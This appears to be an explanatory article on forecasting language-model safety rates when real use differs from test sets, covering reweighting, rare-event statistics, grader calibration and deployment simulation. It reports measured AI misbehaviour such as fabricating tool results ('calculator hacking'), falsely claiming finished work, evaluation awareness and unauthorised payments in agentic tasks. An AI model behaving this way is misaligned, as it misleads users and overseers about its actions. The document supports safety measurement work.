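# Forecasting AI safety rates when real-world use differs from the evaluation set

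## What a safety rate is and why it changes after release

Large language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before a company releases one, it runs the model on a set of test inputs and counts how often it misbehaves, for example by helping a user plan a crime or inventing the result of a web search. After release, the company can count again on real conversations, and the rate may be several times higher or several hundred times lower. Predicting that rate from pre-release evidence is a fairly new problem in AI safety, and most of the tools for it come from statistics and economics.

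A safety rate is the share of a model's responses that a fixed grader labels as a given kind of misbehaviour, so a higher rate means more misbehaviour. The grader is usually a second model with a written instruction, such as a description of what counts as harassment. Serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use, so researchers usually state the rate per 100,000 responses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured such rates in ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses and unsafe help on self-harm in 3.7. In 322.3 of every 100,000, the model presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise. These are production rates, meaning safety rates on real traffic after release. They describe only part of the model's use, because the sample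 covered two weeks and left out enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from outside developers' software.

Behind the single number is an average. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can get a harmless answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Each kind of input x therefore has its own chance, a(x), of producing a response that the grader flags. If p(x) is the share of the test set that x makes up, then

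test rate = Σ p(x) · a(x)

where the sum runs over all kinds of input. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) puts this into practice with 90 prompts and 9,000 responses per model, about 100 for each prompt. The method takes the mean of the 90 failure rates and multiplies it by the number of requests a service handles, which gives an expected number of incidents. At a billion responses, each extra failure per 100,000 adds 10,000 incidents, and models with similar benchmark scores can end up a factor of ten apart. But the mean gives every prompt a weight of 1/90, and no live service receives those 90 prompts in equal numbers. The incident count is a sound forecast only if both p(x) and a(x) carry over to real use.

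Many safety tests are stress tests, whose designers pick inputs that are likely to make a model fail. A stress test can show whether a new model handles the worst cases better than the last one did, and it can reveal dangers too rare to turn up in ordinary traffic. But a developer cannot use it to predict how many people will run into a failure next month. That number helps the developer decide whether a problem should delay a release or needs a filter, and how many staff should be ready to deal with it. Others can also check a forecast against the outcome. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post on the same research as the GPT-5.4 measurements, treats frequency forecasts as a complement to stress tests, which remain necessary for rare and severe failures.

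### Four things that can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between evaluation and deployment that can change a measured rate. The difference may be in the mix of inputs, the model's behaviour on a given input, the system around the model, or the grader.

A stress test deliberately uses a different mix of prompts from real traffic. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" come from production conversations that earlier models handled badly, and according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, error rates on them are not representative of average production traffic. By Williams and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.4 responded unsafely to 21.0% of the harassment prompts, about 330 times its production rate for harassment. The test rate was about 350 times the production rate for self-harm and about 60 times for sexual content. For non-violent wrongdoing,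 the test found no failures, while real traffic had 11.4 per 100,000. Other differences between test and deployment probably contribute to these gaps. Because the gaps vary by category, no single correction factor would convert the test rates into production rates.

A test set can go out of date even if nobody has skewed it on purpose. Researchers at OpenAI raise this problem with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They say that misbehaviour depends on the context that elicits it and that people now use AI for different things, so older conversations may not bring out the same failures at the same rates.

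The model's behaviour on the same kind of input can change too. One possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A simpler one is that developers update models after release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an update to GPT-5, which kept its name, cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental-health conversations by an estimated 65% in live traffic. Economists call a lasting change in the process behind a series of figures a structural break, and this update would have been one for a forecaster who knew only the old GPT-5.

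A model runs within a system that includes the tools it can call, the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. OpenAI runs many of its tests without these safeguards to see what the model does unaided. The GPT-6 Astra card reports a direct measurement of one safeguard's effect. In simulated office work, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments, in 18.8% of cases. Instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, which real users get by default, reduced this to 8.0%. For Astra, the same instructions reduced the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so a correction factor based on Sol would have greatly overstated their effect on Astra.

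Finally, a safety rate depends on the grader. In the repeated-prompt study, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.10% of its responses. Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of its responses, far more often than GPT-OSS. Which model fails more often depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. Definitions of failure also change over time. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because its policies and graders evolve, so Williams and colleagues had to use recomputed GPT-5 test scores.

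Grading errors distort a measured rate more when the misbehavior is rare. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and that the grader catches 80% of these cases but also flags one harmless response in 10,000. The measured rate will be 18 per 100,000, made up of 8 real cases and 10 false ones. If the developer then halves the true rate, the measured rate will fall by only 22%, to 14. Human judges are also an imperfect standard, since the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. To handle grading errors, Williams and colleagues define their rates as whatever the grader outputs, errors included. They freeze the grader's instructions before release and run the same grader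 on production traffic afterwards. The two figures are then comparable, provided the grader errs about as often on live conversations as on test ones.

### Splitting the gap in two

Calculation is easier if the four sources are reduced to two, input shift and behaviour shift. Input shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the model's behaviour on each input stays the same. Behaviour shift is a change in how often the model misbehaves on the same kind of input. Statisticians call input shift covariate shift and behaviour shift concept shift. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) calls behaviour shift conditional shift.

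Write q(x) for the share of live traffic that x makes up and b(x) for the chance of a flagged response in live use. The production rate is then Σ q(x) · b(x). Now imagine a test with the live mix but the old behaviour, which would give Σ q(x) · a(x). Adding and subtracting this imaginary rate splits the gap:

production rate − test rate = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) · a(x) + Σ q(x) · (b(x) − a(x))

The sum that contains q(x) − p(x) is the input-shift term, and the sum that contains b(x) − a(x) is the behaviour-shift term. Demographers have split differences between two rates this way since the 1950s. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies the same formula to the average loss of any prediction model. Setting the loss to 1 for a flagged response and 0 otherwise gives the version here. Changes to the model, the surrounding system and the grader all alter b(x), so the behaviour-shift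 term includes all of them. To isolate the model's contribution, a developer has to hold the system and the grader constant.

In an invented example, a chatbot handles plain chat and requests that need tools, such as searching the web or sending an email.

| | Share of test | Share of live use | Failures per 100,000 in the test | Failures per 100,000 in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 60% | 10 | 10 |
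| Tool use | 10% | 40% | 100 | 150 |

The test rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 per 100,000. If only the mix changed, the production rate would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46, more than double the test rate, even though the rate within each category stayed the same. If the tool-use rate also rose to its live value of 150, the production rate would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 150 = 66. Input shift accounts for 27 of the 47-point gap between test and production, and behaviour shift accounts for the other 20.

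Those shares depend on the order of the steps. If the behaviour changes first, while tool use is still 10% of the traffic, behaviour shift adds only 5 and moving to the live mix then adds 42. Each share differs by 15 between the two orders because the extra failures on the extra tool use result from both causes together. The formula above measures input shift at the test's failure rates, which is the natural choice for forecasting because a developer has no other failure rates before release.

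The sizes of the input shift and behaviour shift also depend on the categories, because a change in the mix of inputs within a category counts as behaviour shift. Suppose that tool use in the test was 80% lookups, which fail 50 times per 100,000, and 20% payments, which fail 300 times per 100,000, for an average of 100. If live tool use is 60% lookups and 40% payments, the average rises to 150 even though the model behaves the same on each. A developer who sorts traffic only into chat and tool use will record a behaviour shift of 20, while one who also separates payments from lookups will record none and attribute the whole gap of 47 to input shift.

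Researchers often take the shortcut of assuming there is no behaviour shift. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) describes the standard covariate-shift assumption as keeping the part of the gap that comes from the inputs and treating the rest as zero. In the example, a developer who knew the live mix and made this assumption would forecast 46, which is 20 too low. Ulichney and Coston rely on the assumption themselves but acknowledge that no one can test it directly with the data available before deployment.

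The formula also requires that every kind of live input appeared in the test. If 5% of live use comes from a feature that launched after testing ended, a(x) has no value for those inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) addresses the same problem in ordinary prediction models. In one example, a model predicts whether a person has a job, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower in Maryland because it has more of the people who were already hard for the model to classify, because people with the same demographics have different job prospects there, or because it has groups that hardly exist in West Virginia. Cai and colleagues compare behaviour only on inputs that are common in both places and give rare or unseen inputs a separate term, for which they recommend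 collecting new examples. Likewise, if a kind of request was never in a safety test, its failure rate can't be calculated from the test results.

### Counting rare failures

All these rates are estimates from a finite number of responses. If the true rate is r and a developer grades N independent responses, the number flagged as failures, K, follows a binomial distribution. Its average is N · r, and for small r its standard deviation is close to the square root of N · r. Precision therefore depends on the number of failures in the sample rather than the total number of responses. At a true rate of 19 per 100,000, a test of 100,000 responses contains 19 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4, or 23% of the average. A test of 10,000 contains 1.9 on average, and about 15% of such tests would contain none.

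In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 2.1 times as many. If the counts are treated as independent, a 95% interval for that ratio is roughly 1.4 to 3.2. Chance is unlikely to explain Astra's lower count, but the size of the improvement is quite uncertain even after more than 50,000 tasks.

A count of zero needs special handling. The plain estimate K/N is then zero, and as a forecast this amounts to saying that the misbehaviour cannot happen. GPT-5.1 had no extremism failures on the Challenging Prompts and 2.0 per 100,000 in production. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys estimate instead:

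(K + 1/2) / (N + 1)

This estimate adds half a failure and half a non-failure to the data. It is the mean of the posterior distribution under a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, a standard choice when little is known about a proportion. For 19 failures in 100,000 responses it gives 19.5 per 100,000, and for no failures it gives 0.5. When a small test finds no failures, the estimate mostly reflects the size of the test. Zero failures in 1,000 responses gives 50 per 100,000, which is higher than 14 of the 20 production rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4.

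The same 20 rates range from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, so the difference between forecast and outcome is a poor guide to how wrong a forecast was. The usual measure is multiplicative error, the larger of forecast divided by outcome and outcome divided by forecast. If the true rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by 1.5x. Williams and colleagues made their GPT-5.4 forecasts by deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with the new model. They predicted 127.2 for fabricated facts and later measured 322.3. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, they predicted 1.7 and measured 35.2. The fabricated-facts forecast had about six times the absolute error, but it was off by 2.5x, while the calculator forecast was off by 21x. Anyone who had planned for 17 cases of calculator hacking per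 million responses would have faced 352. In the invented example, the raw test rate of 19 is off by 3.5x, and the forecast of 46, which corrects for the mix, is off by 1.4x.

Ratios penalise a forecast of half the outcome as much as a forecast of double, although a developer deciding on a release will usually regret an underestimate more. They also don't account for chance. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts a rate of 4 per 100,000, and the developer grades 50,000 responses after release. About one time in seven, the sample will contain no failures, the Jeffreys estimate of the outcome will be 1 per 100,000, and the perfect forecast will score an error of 4x. For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues therefore used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which for a forecast f and K failures in N responses is −(K log f + (N − K) log(1 − f)). It measures how surprising the observed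 count would be if the forecast were true, so a miss that rests on two or three events adds little to the score. However, common misbehaviour dominates the average. When they compared their forecasts with the previous model's production rates, fabricated facts affected the total about 700 times as much as self-harm did.

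## Reweighting the evaluation set to match real use

If the mix of inputs changes after release but the model's behaviour does not, a developer can correct the forecast without running any new tests. The method, importance weighting, counts each graded test response more or less heavily depending on how common its kind of input is in live use. It has four steps:

1. Choose features that sort inputs into groups, or strata, such as the topic of a request or whether it needs a tool.
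2. Estimate each stratum's share of the test set, p(x), and its share of live traffic, q(x).
3. Divide the live share by the test share to get the importance weight, w(x) = q(x) / p(x).
4. Multiply each response's grade by the weight of its stratum, and average the results.

With y = 1 for a flagged response and y = 0 for any other, the forecast from N test responses is

forecast = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · yᵢ

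In the chat and tool-use example, chat makes up 90% of the test and 60% of live use, so its weight is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67. Tool use makes up 10% of the test and 40% of live use, so its weight is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. A test of 100,000 responses contains, on average, 9 chat failures and 10 tool-use failures. After weighting, these count as 9 × 0.67 + 10 × 4 = 46 failures, so the forecast is 46 failures per 100,000 responses, compared with 19 without weighting.

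The method works because the test shares cancel. On average the forecast equals Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · a(x), which is Σ q(x) · a(x), the rate the model would have on the live mix if it behaved as it did in the test. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that this kind of estimate is almost unbiased for any measure of error, including one that scores a failure as 1 and everything else as 0. In one simulation, they fitted lines to 150 points from one range of inputs and used them to predict values in a neighbouring range. When they chose among 11 versions of the line by weighted error, the average error on new points was 0.077, compared with 0.356 when they chose by unweighted error and a best possible 0.069.

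Pollsters use the same correction. If young people make up 10% of a poll's respondents and 20% of the population, each young respondent counts twice. Statisticians call this post-stratification when they sort the sample into strata after collecting it. They multiply each stratum's failure rate by its population share and add the results, which gives the same number as the formula above. Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, brought the idea to predictive models and is the usual source for the term covariate shift. Its main result is that when a model of the wrong form is fitted to data from the wrong mix of inputs, the best weight in large samples is an input's population density divided by its density in the data, whereas equal weights are best if the model has the right form.

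Researchers have begun to apply these weights to tests of language models. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites test prompts in the styles of different people, but some prompts yield no usable rewrite. To keep these losses from changing the test's difficulty, the method sorts the original prompts into ten strata by how well all the models did on them, then restores each stratum to its original share. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweights the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using published results for 15 models. The new weights changed the models' scores but not their ranking. A developer may therefore be able to tell which of two models is safer without weights, but forecasting a rate requires an accurate score.

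The shares must also use the same unit as the rate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives the example of a bridge with a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. The average span is 5 metres long, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the longer one, so the average over the walk is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a conversation with 20 responses counts 20 times in a rate per response. If each test prompt gets one response and the developer measures live shares by counting conversations, topics that people discuss at length will get too little weight.

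### What the weights cost in precision

A weighted average is less precise than a plain average of the same number of responses, because a few heavily weighted responses dominate it. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision. Suppose that every grade has the same variance, σ². The weighted average Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ then has variance σ² · Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)², while a plain average of n responses has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives

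effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, the weights add up to 90,000 × 2/3 + 10,000 × 4 = 100,000. Their squares add up to 90,000 × 4/9 + 10,000 × 16 = 200,000. The effective sample size is 100,000² / 200,000 = 50,000, half the actual sample size.

For rare failures, even that figure is too optimistic. Tool use fails ten times as often as chat, so its grades have about ten times the variance, and they get the larger weight. The variance of a count of rare events is about equal to its average, so the variance of the weighted count is 9 × 4/9 + 10 × 16 = 164. The standard deviation is 12.8, or 28% of the forecast of 46. A test with the live mix would reach the same precision with 28,000 responses. The forecast depends mainly on the ten tool-use failures, which contribute 40 of the 46.

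A developer who knows the live mix in advance can avoid this loss by testing more of the kinds of use that fail often. The standard rule in survey design is to sample each stratum in proportion to its population share times the standard deviation within it. Here that gives a test set of 68% tool use and 32% chat. After reweighting, the forecast still averages 46, and its standard deviation is 5.9, compared with 6.8 for a test set with the live mix.

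The choice of features decides how much the weights can correct. In one version of the example, live tool use contains more payments than the test did, and payments fail six times as often as lookups. With separate strata for the two, the calculation becomes:

| | Test responses | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90,000 | 9 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Lookups | 8,000 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
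| Payments | 2,000 | 6 | 8 | 48 |

The weighted failures add up to 66, the true production rate. But six payment failures account for 48 of that total, and the standard deviation rises to 21.

A good set of features includes whatever affects the failure rate and little else, because features unrelated to misbehaviour add noise without correcting the forecast. Suppose the test was 95% English, live traffic is 80% English, and the model fails equally often in every language. If the developer adds language as a feature alongside chat and tool use, the average forecast stays at 46 but the effective sample size falls from 50,000 to 34,000. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that this happens even when the developer knows the weights exactly.

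### Weights from a classifier

Conversations don't arrive sorted into strata, and test inputs may differ from live ones in ways that nobody has thought to list. A classifier can then supply the weights. The developer pools the test inputs with a sample of live inputs, turns each into a list of numbers, and trains the classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that input x came from live traffic. By Bayes' rule,

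w(x) = [π(x) / (1 − π(x))] × (number of test inputs / number of live inputs)

In the example, a pool of 100,000 test inputs and 100,000 live inputs contains 10,000 tool-use requests from the test set and 40,000 from live traffic. A good classifier gives these requests π = 0.8, so their weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, as before. For chat, π is 0.4 and the weight is 0.67. If the pool has only 20,000 live inputs, π for tool use falls to 0.44 and the first factor, π / (1 − π), falls to 0.8. The second factor, the ratio of test to live inputs, is then 5, so the weight is still 4.

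The method takes little work because nobody has to grade the live inputs. It also avoids estimating the probability of every possible conversation, which is hard. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, derived a correction that doesn't require modeling either the test distribution or the live one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends logistic regression for the classifier. If the two samples are equally large, the weight for an input x is exp(h(x)), where h(x) is the regression's score for x.

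When π is close to 1, small errors in it can produce large errors in the weights. The first factor is 49 at π = 0.98 and 99 at π = 0.99. The classifier therefore has to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the inputs it gives a probability of 0.9 are live. The procedure in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) also computes weights only for test inputs that were not used to train the classifier, since a classifier can memorise its training examples and give them probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

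Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, gave the first proof that weights from logistic regression give an accurate average, under certain assumptions about the two distributions. Their bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the largest error allowed. To forecast a safety rate to within 10 per 100,000, ε must be 0.0001, which makes 1/ε⁸ equal to 10³². Developers of language models can't rely on a guarantee that requires so many samples, though the method may need far fewer in practice, since the proof covers the average of any bounded quantity.

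Raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1 also limits large weights. Sugiyama and colleagues describe this for fitting models, but they keep the full weights for measuring error. The example shows why a forecaster should also keep the full weights. With a power of one half, the weights become 0.82 and 2, and the effective sample size rises to 87,000. But the forecast, after division by the average weight, falls to 29 per 100,000, which is closer to the uncorrected 19 than to the 46 obtained with full weights.

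Jiao and colleagues reduce the number of features instead. Their method uses labelled examples to learn a short summary of each input that keeps what predicts the outcome, then trains the classifier on the summaries. In tests on six datasets, it had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. However, they warn that a summary can lose relevant information, and behaviour will then seem to differ between test and live use. A safety test with 19 failures provides little data for learning which features matter.

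All of this requires inputs from real use, which a new model doesn't have before release. Developers therefore have to use the previous model's traffic, although people may bring different requests to a better model. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of this substitution by having GPT-5.4 respond both to conversations from GPT-5.2's time and to conversations from its own. For each of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the two rates differed by at most about 2.5x.

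### When weighting fails

Importance weighting depends on two conditions. The first is overlap, which means that every kind of input in live use must also appear in the evaluation set. The reverse is not required, because test inputs that never occur in live use get a weight of zero. The second is that, for inputs with the same features, the model must behave the same way in the evaluation as in live use.

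Suppose again that 5% of live use comes from a feature launched after testing, leaving 57% for chat and 38% for other tools. Reweighting can't account for the new feature because the test set has no examples of it. The weights for chat and the older tools are 0.63 and 3.8, and the forecast is 44 per 100,000. If the new feature fails 500 times per 100,000, the production rate is 69. The weights average 0.95 instead of 1, which is a warning sign. Developers often rescale weights to average 1, which removes the warning and gives a forecast of 46. This assumes that the new feature fails at the same rate as the rest of live use. Without such an assumption, the production rate could be anywhere from 44 to 5,044. Adil and Błasiok note that if test and live inputs have nothing in common, estimation is impossible even for someone who knows both distributions exactly. Inputs for which the classifier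 gives a π close to 1 are good candidates for further testing, because the test set contains almost nothing like them.

Weighting can also give inaccurate forecasts when an input is merely rare in the test. If tool use were 0.1% of the test, a run of 100,000 responses would include 100 tool-use responses, each with a weight of 400. Nine times in ten, none of the 100 would fail, and the forecast would be 6 per 100,000. If any did fail, the forecast would be at least 406. The method would still be unbiased, because the forecasts would average 46, but no single forecast would be close to that average.

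Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied how much a developer can guarantee when the weights are uncertain. In their setting, an operator wants a question-answering system to answer at least a given share of live questions by itself, with at most a given share of those answers wrong. They proved that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no amount of data is enough to guarantee both in every case that the limit allows. A guarantee becomes possible, though still hard to obtain, if the operator fixes a set of strata in advance and the shift follows them. In 1,024 simulated settings, their procedure issued a guarantee in 583 when it had the exact weights and in 8 when it had to estimate them. None of those guarantees was false.

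The second condition does not hold in the original example, because tool use fails more often in live use than in the test. Reweighting gives 46, but the production rate is 66. A larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Finer strata will fix the estimate if the cause is a hidden shift from lookups to payments, as in the table above. No choice of strata will help if the cause is evaluation awareness or a change in the model or the software around it, because the test then contains no examples of the live behaviour.

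Tests made of earlier failures have a related problem. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real user prompts, but reweighting them by topic wouldn't make them representative, because a harassment prompt that a model has already failed on is not a typical harassment prompt. GPT-5.4's failure rate on these prompts was about 330 times its live rate. The two rates would be consistent if prompts this difficult made up 0.3% of traffic and the model never failed on the rest. To use the test for a forecast, a developer would need to measure how much of the traffic is this difficult, which can't be determined from topic labels.

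### Doubly robust estimators and selective labels

Instead of weighting, a developer can fit a model â(x) that predicts the failure rate from the features and average its predictions over live inputs. This works if â is right. Weighting works if w is right. A doubly robust estimator combines them so that only one has to be right:

forecast = average of â(x) over live inputs + average of w(x) · (y − â(x)) over test responses

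The second term uses the weighted test results to correct the predictions. Suppose â is right about chat, at 10 failures per 100,000, but predicts 60 for tool use when the test rate is 100. The first term is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30. The test has 10 tool-use failures where â predicts 6, and the 4 extra failures have a weight of 4, which adds 16. The forecast is 46. If instead â is right and the developer wrongly gives tool use a weight of 2, the second term is zero on average and the forecast is again 46. With both mistakes, the forecast is 38, which is 8 too low. This error is the product of the two mistakes (a weight off by 2 and a rate off by 40) and the 10% of the test that they affect. Because the errors multiply, two fairly good estimates can give a very good forecast. But the estimator does not protect against a new feature or a change in behaviour, since both â and w rely on the test.

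The developer may also have grades for only some of the responses, for example because human reviewers see only conversations that users reported. Statisticians call these selective labels because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. If reviewers grade 5% of chat responses and 50% of tool-use responses, each graded chat response needs a weight of 20 and each graded tool-use response a weight of 2. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses weights of this kind to adjust a safety detector with a labelled sample that contains different fractions of safe and unsafe examples.

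Ulichney and Coston deal with selective labels and covariate shift together. Their estimator gives each labelled case two weights, the importance weight and the inverse of the probability that a case with its features gets a label. It also includes a doubly robust correction to reduce the effect of errors in either weight. They tested it on records from US intensive-care units, where doctors learn some outcomes only for patients whose blood they decide to test. A prediction model trained at one hospital was applied at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The main experiment used real patients but simulated outcomes, so the true error was known. Older patients had a higher risk, and their outcomes were less likely to be recorded.

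The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for differences in patients was biased at all three, and its bias grew as labelling depended more on age. One that corrected only for missing labels did well at a comparison hospital with typical patients but was biased at the other two. The combined estimator's advantage was smaller in total error. One of the simpler estimators did about as well at two of the hospitals, and the results at the third were too noisy to tell.

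Ulichney and Coston also tested what happens when their assumptions fail. When a hidden factor affected both the outcome and the chance of a label, all the estimators became more biased as its influence grew. They also became more biased when the link between features and outcomes changed. User reports of chatbot failures probably involve such a hidden factor, because people are more likely to report failures they notice. Users who believe a confident fabrication will rarely report it, whatever the topic. A developer can avoid the problem by grading a random sample.

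### Calibrated graders and old responses

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested weighting and grader correction on language models. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and collected responses from five systems. The baseline was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The others were an identical copy, a larger Llama model, the baseline with a different system prompt, and a version that gave deliberately unhelpful responses. GPT-5 scored every response for quality, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. GPT-4.1 nano, a grader about 16 times cheaper, also scored every response.

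The cheap grader put pairs of systems in the right order 91% of the time, but its average scores were biased. In 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals around them never contained the true value. Landesberg and Narayan then calibrated the grader on a small sample that also had GPT-5 scores, fitting a curve that converts the cheap score into the expected GPT-5 score. This reduced the typical error by 72%, and with a suitable method for calculating the intervals, about 95% of them contained the true value. The curve still overrated the unhelpful system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they recommend checking it on 50 to 200 expensive labels for each new system. That is enough to check average quality but not rare misbehaviour, because at a failure rate of 20 per 100,000, 200 responses contain 0.04 failures on average.

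Calibration of this kind can also fail when the share of bad responses changes. In a separate experiment on which of two answers people preferred, the first answer won 51% of the time. When Landesberg and Narayan fitted the curve on a sample in which it won only 30% of the time, the estimates were 0.14 too low. An older correction stayed within 0.007 of the truth. It uses the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures that it catches) and its false-positive rate:

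true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Safety tests usually contain far more failures than live traffic, which favours the older correction. For the earlier grader, which measured 18 per 100,000, the correction recovers the true rate of 10. But the estimate of the false-positive rate has to be very accurate. If the developer estimates it at 1.5 in 10,000 when it is actually 1 in 10,000, the correction gives 3.8 per 100,000.

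Landesberg and Narayan also tried to judge new systems using only the baseline's old responses. This method weights each response, rather than each input, by the probability that the new system would write it divided by the probability that the baseline would. These ratios become extreme because they multiply over every token, or word fragment. If the new system gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% higher than the baseline does, the ratio is 145. For the three systems that differed from the baseline, the effective sample size was below 1% of the real one. Even for the identical copy, it was 26% instead of the expected 100%, which suggests that the probabilities were unreliable.

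A smoothing step raised the effective sample size above 80% for every system, yet the weighted scores ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Smoothing evened out the weights but didn't add the missing responses. Only 19% to 49% of the baseline's responses were of a kind that the three different systems would typically write. A high effective sample size means that a few responses don't dominate the average, but the sample may still not cover what the new system does.

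Having each system write new responses and scoring them with the calibrated grader ranked the systems correctly 94% of the time. A doubly robust estimator that also used the old responses did no better. Since generating text takes little compute, a developer with access to the new model has little reason to reweight an old model's responses and needs weights only for the inputs.

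## Replaying real conversations through the new model

A developer that already runs a chatbot can often avoid weighting the inputs too, by taking requests directly from recent traffic and having the new model respond to them. Each kind of request appears in that traffic about as often as people make it. Williams and colleagues used this method, called deployment simulation, for their GPT-5.4 forecasts. It estimates the same quantity as reweighting, Σ q(x) · a(x), but needs neither strata nor a classifier. Here q(x) is the mix of requests that people sent to the previous model, so the forecast doesn't account for any change in what they ask of the new one.

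### The five steps

Suppose a user asks a chatbot running the current model, Y, for flights to Lisbon, gets a list, and then asks which flight is cheapest with a suitcase. The developer wants to know how a new model, X, would behave in conversations like this one.

The developer first samples prefixes by drawing user messages uniformly at random from Y's recent traffic. If the draw lands on the question about the suitcase, the developer keeps the conversation through that question, including Y's list of flights, and deletes everything after it. Longer conversations are drawn more often because they contain more user messages, and this weighting is needed to estimate a rate per response.

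In the second step, model X writes the next response, using software that imitates the live product. Williams and colleagues write X → Y for the responses that X gives to prefixes from model Y's traffic. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 continued conversations people had with GPT-5.2.

Third, an automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Fourth, the developer adds any important finds to the list, finalises the grader's instructions for every category, and measures the share of X's responses that the grader flags in each one. That share is the forecast for the category, with no further conversion.

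In the last step, after release, the developer runs the same graders on X's real traffic and checks how close the forecasts came and whether each rate rose or fell as predicted. A second audit looks for important kinds of misbehaviour that the first one missed.

X generates only one response per prefix, so in the flight example it has to continue from Y's list, even if its own first response would have been a question about luggage. The simulation also can't show how the user would have reacted to X. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments by Williams and colleagues.

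### The test on GPT-5 models

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. GPT-5 supplied only prefixes and starting rates, so the four releases gave three sets of forecasts.

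Each set covers 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment, help with crime, and encouraging a user to depend emotionally on the chatbot. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 graded the last response in each conversation. For the deception categories it also read the chain of thought, which can show that a false statement was not a mistake.

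The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they preregistered the study, publicly filing their forecasts, scoring rule and statistical tests before they looked at the outcomes. The outcomes came from the second and third weeks after release.

They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first was a persistence forecast, which assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did. The second converted GPT-5.4's scores on the Challenging Prompts into production rates, using the relation between the two in earlier models. This method was available for only nine categories of disallowed content.

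The most basic question for a release decision is whether a problem will become more or less common, so Williams and colleagues compared simulated rates for the new and old models. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The production rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0, so the simulated rates were too low for both models but correctly predicted an increase.

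In the nine categories that the Challenging Prompts cover, 13 production rates changed by at least 1.5x from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

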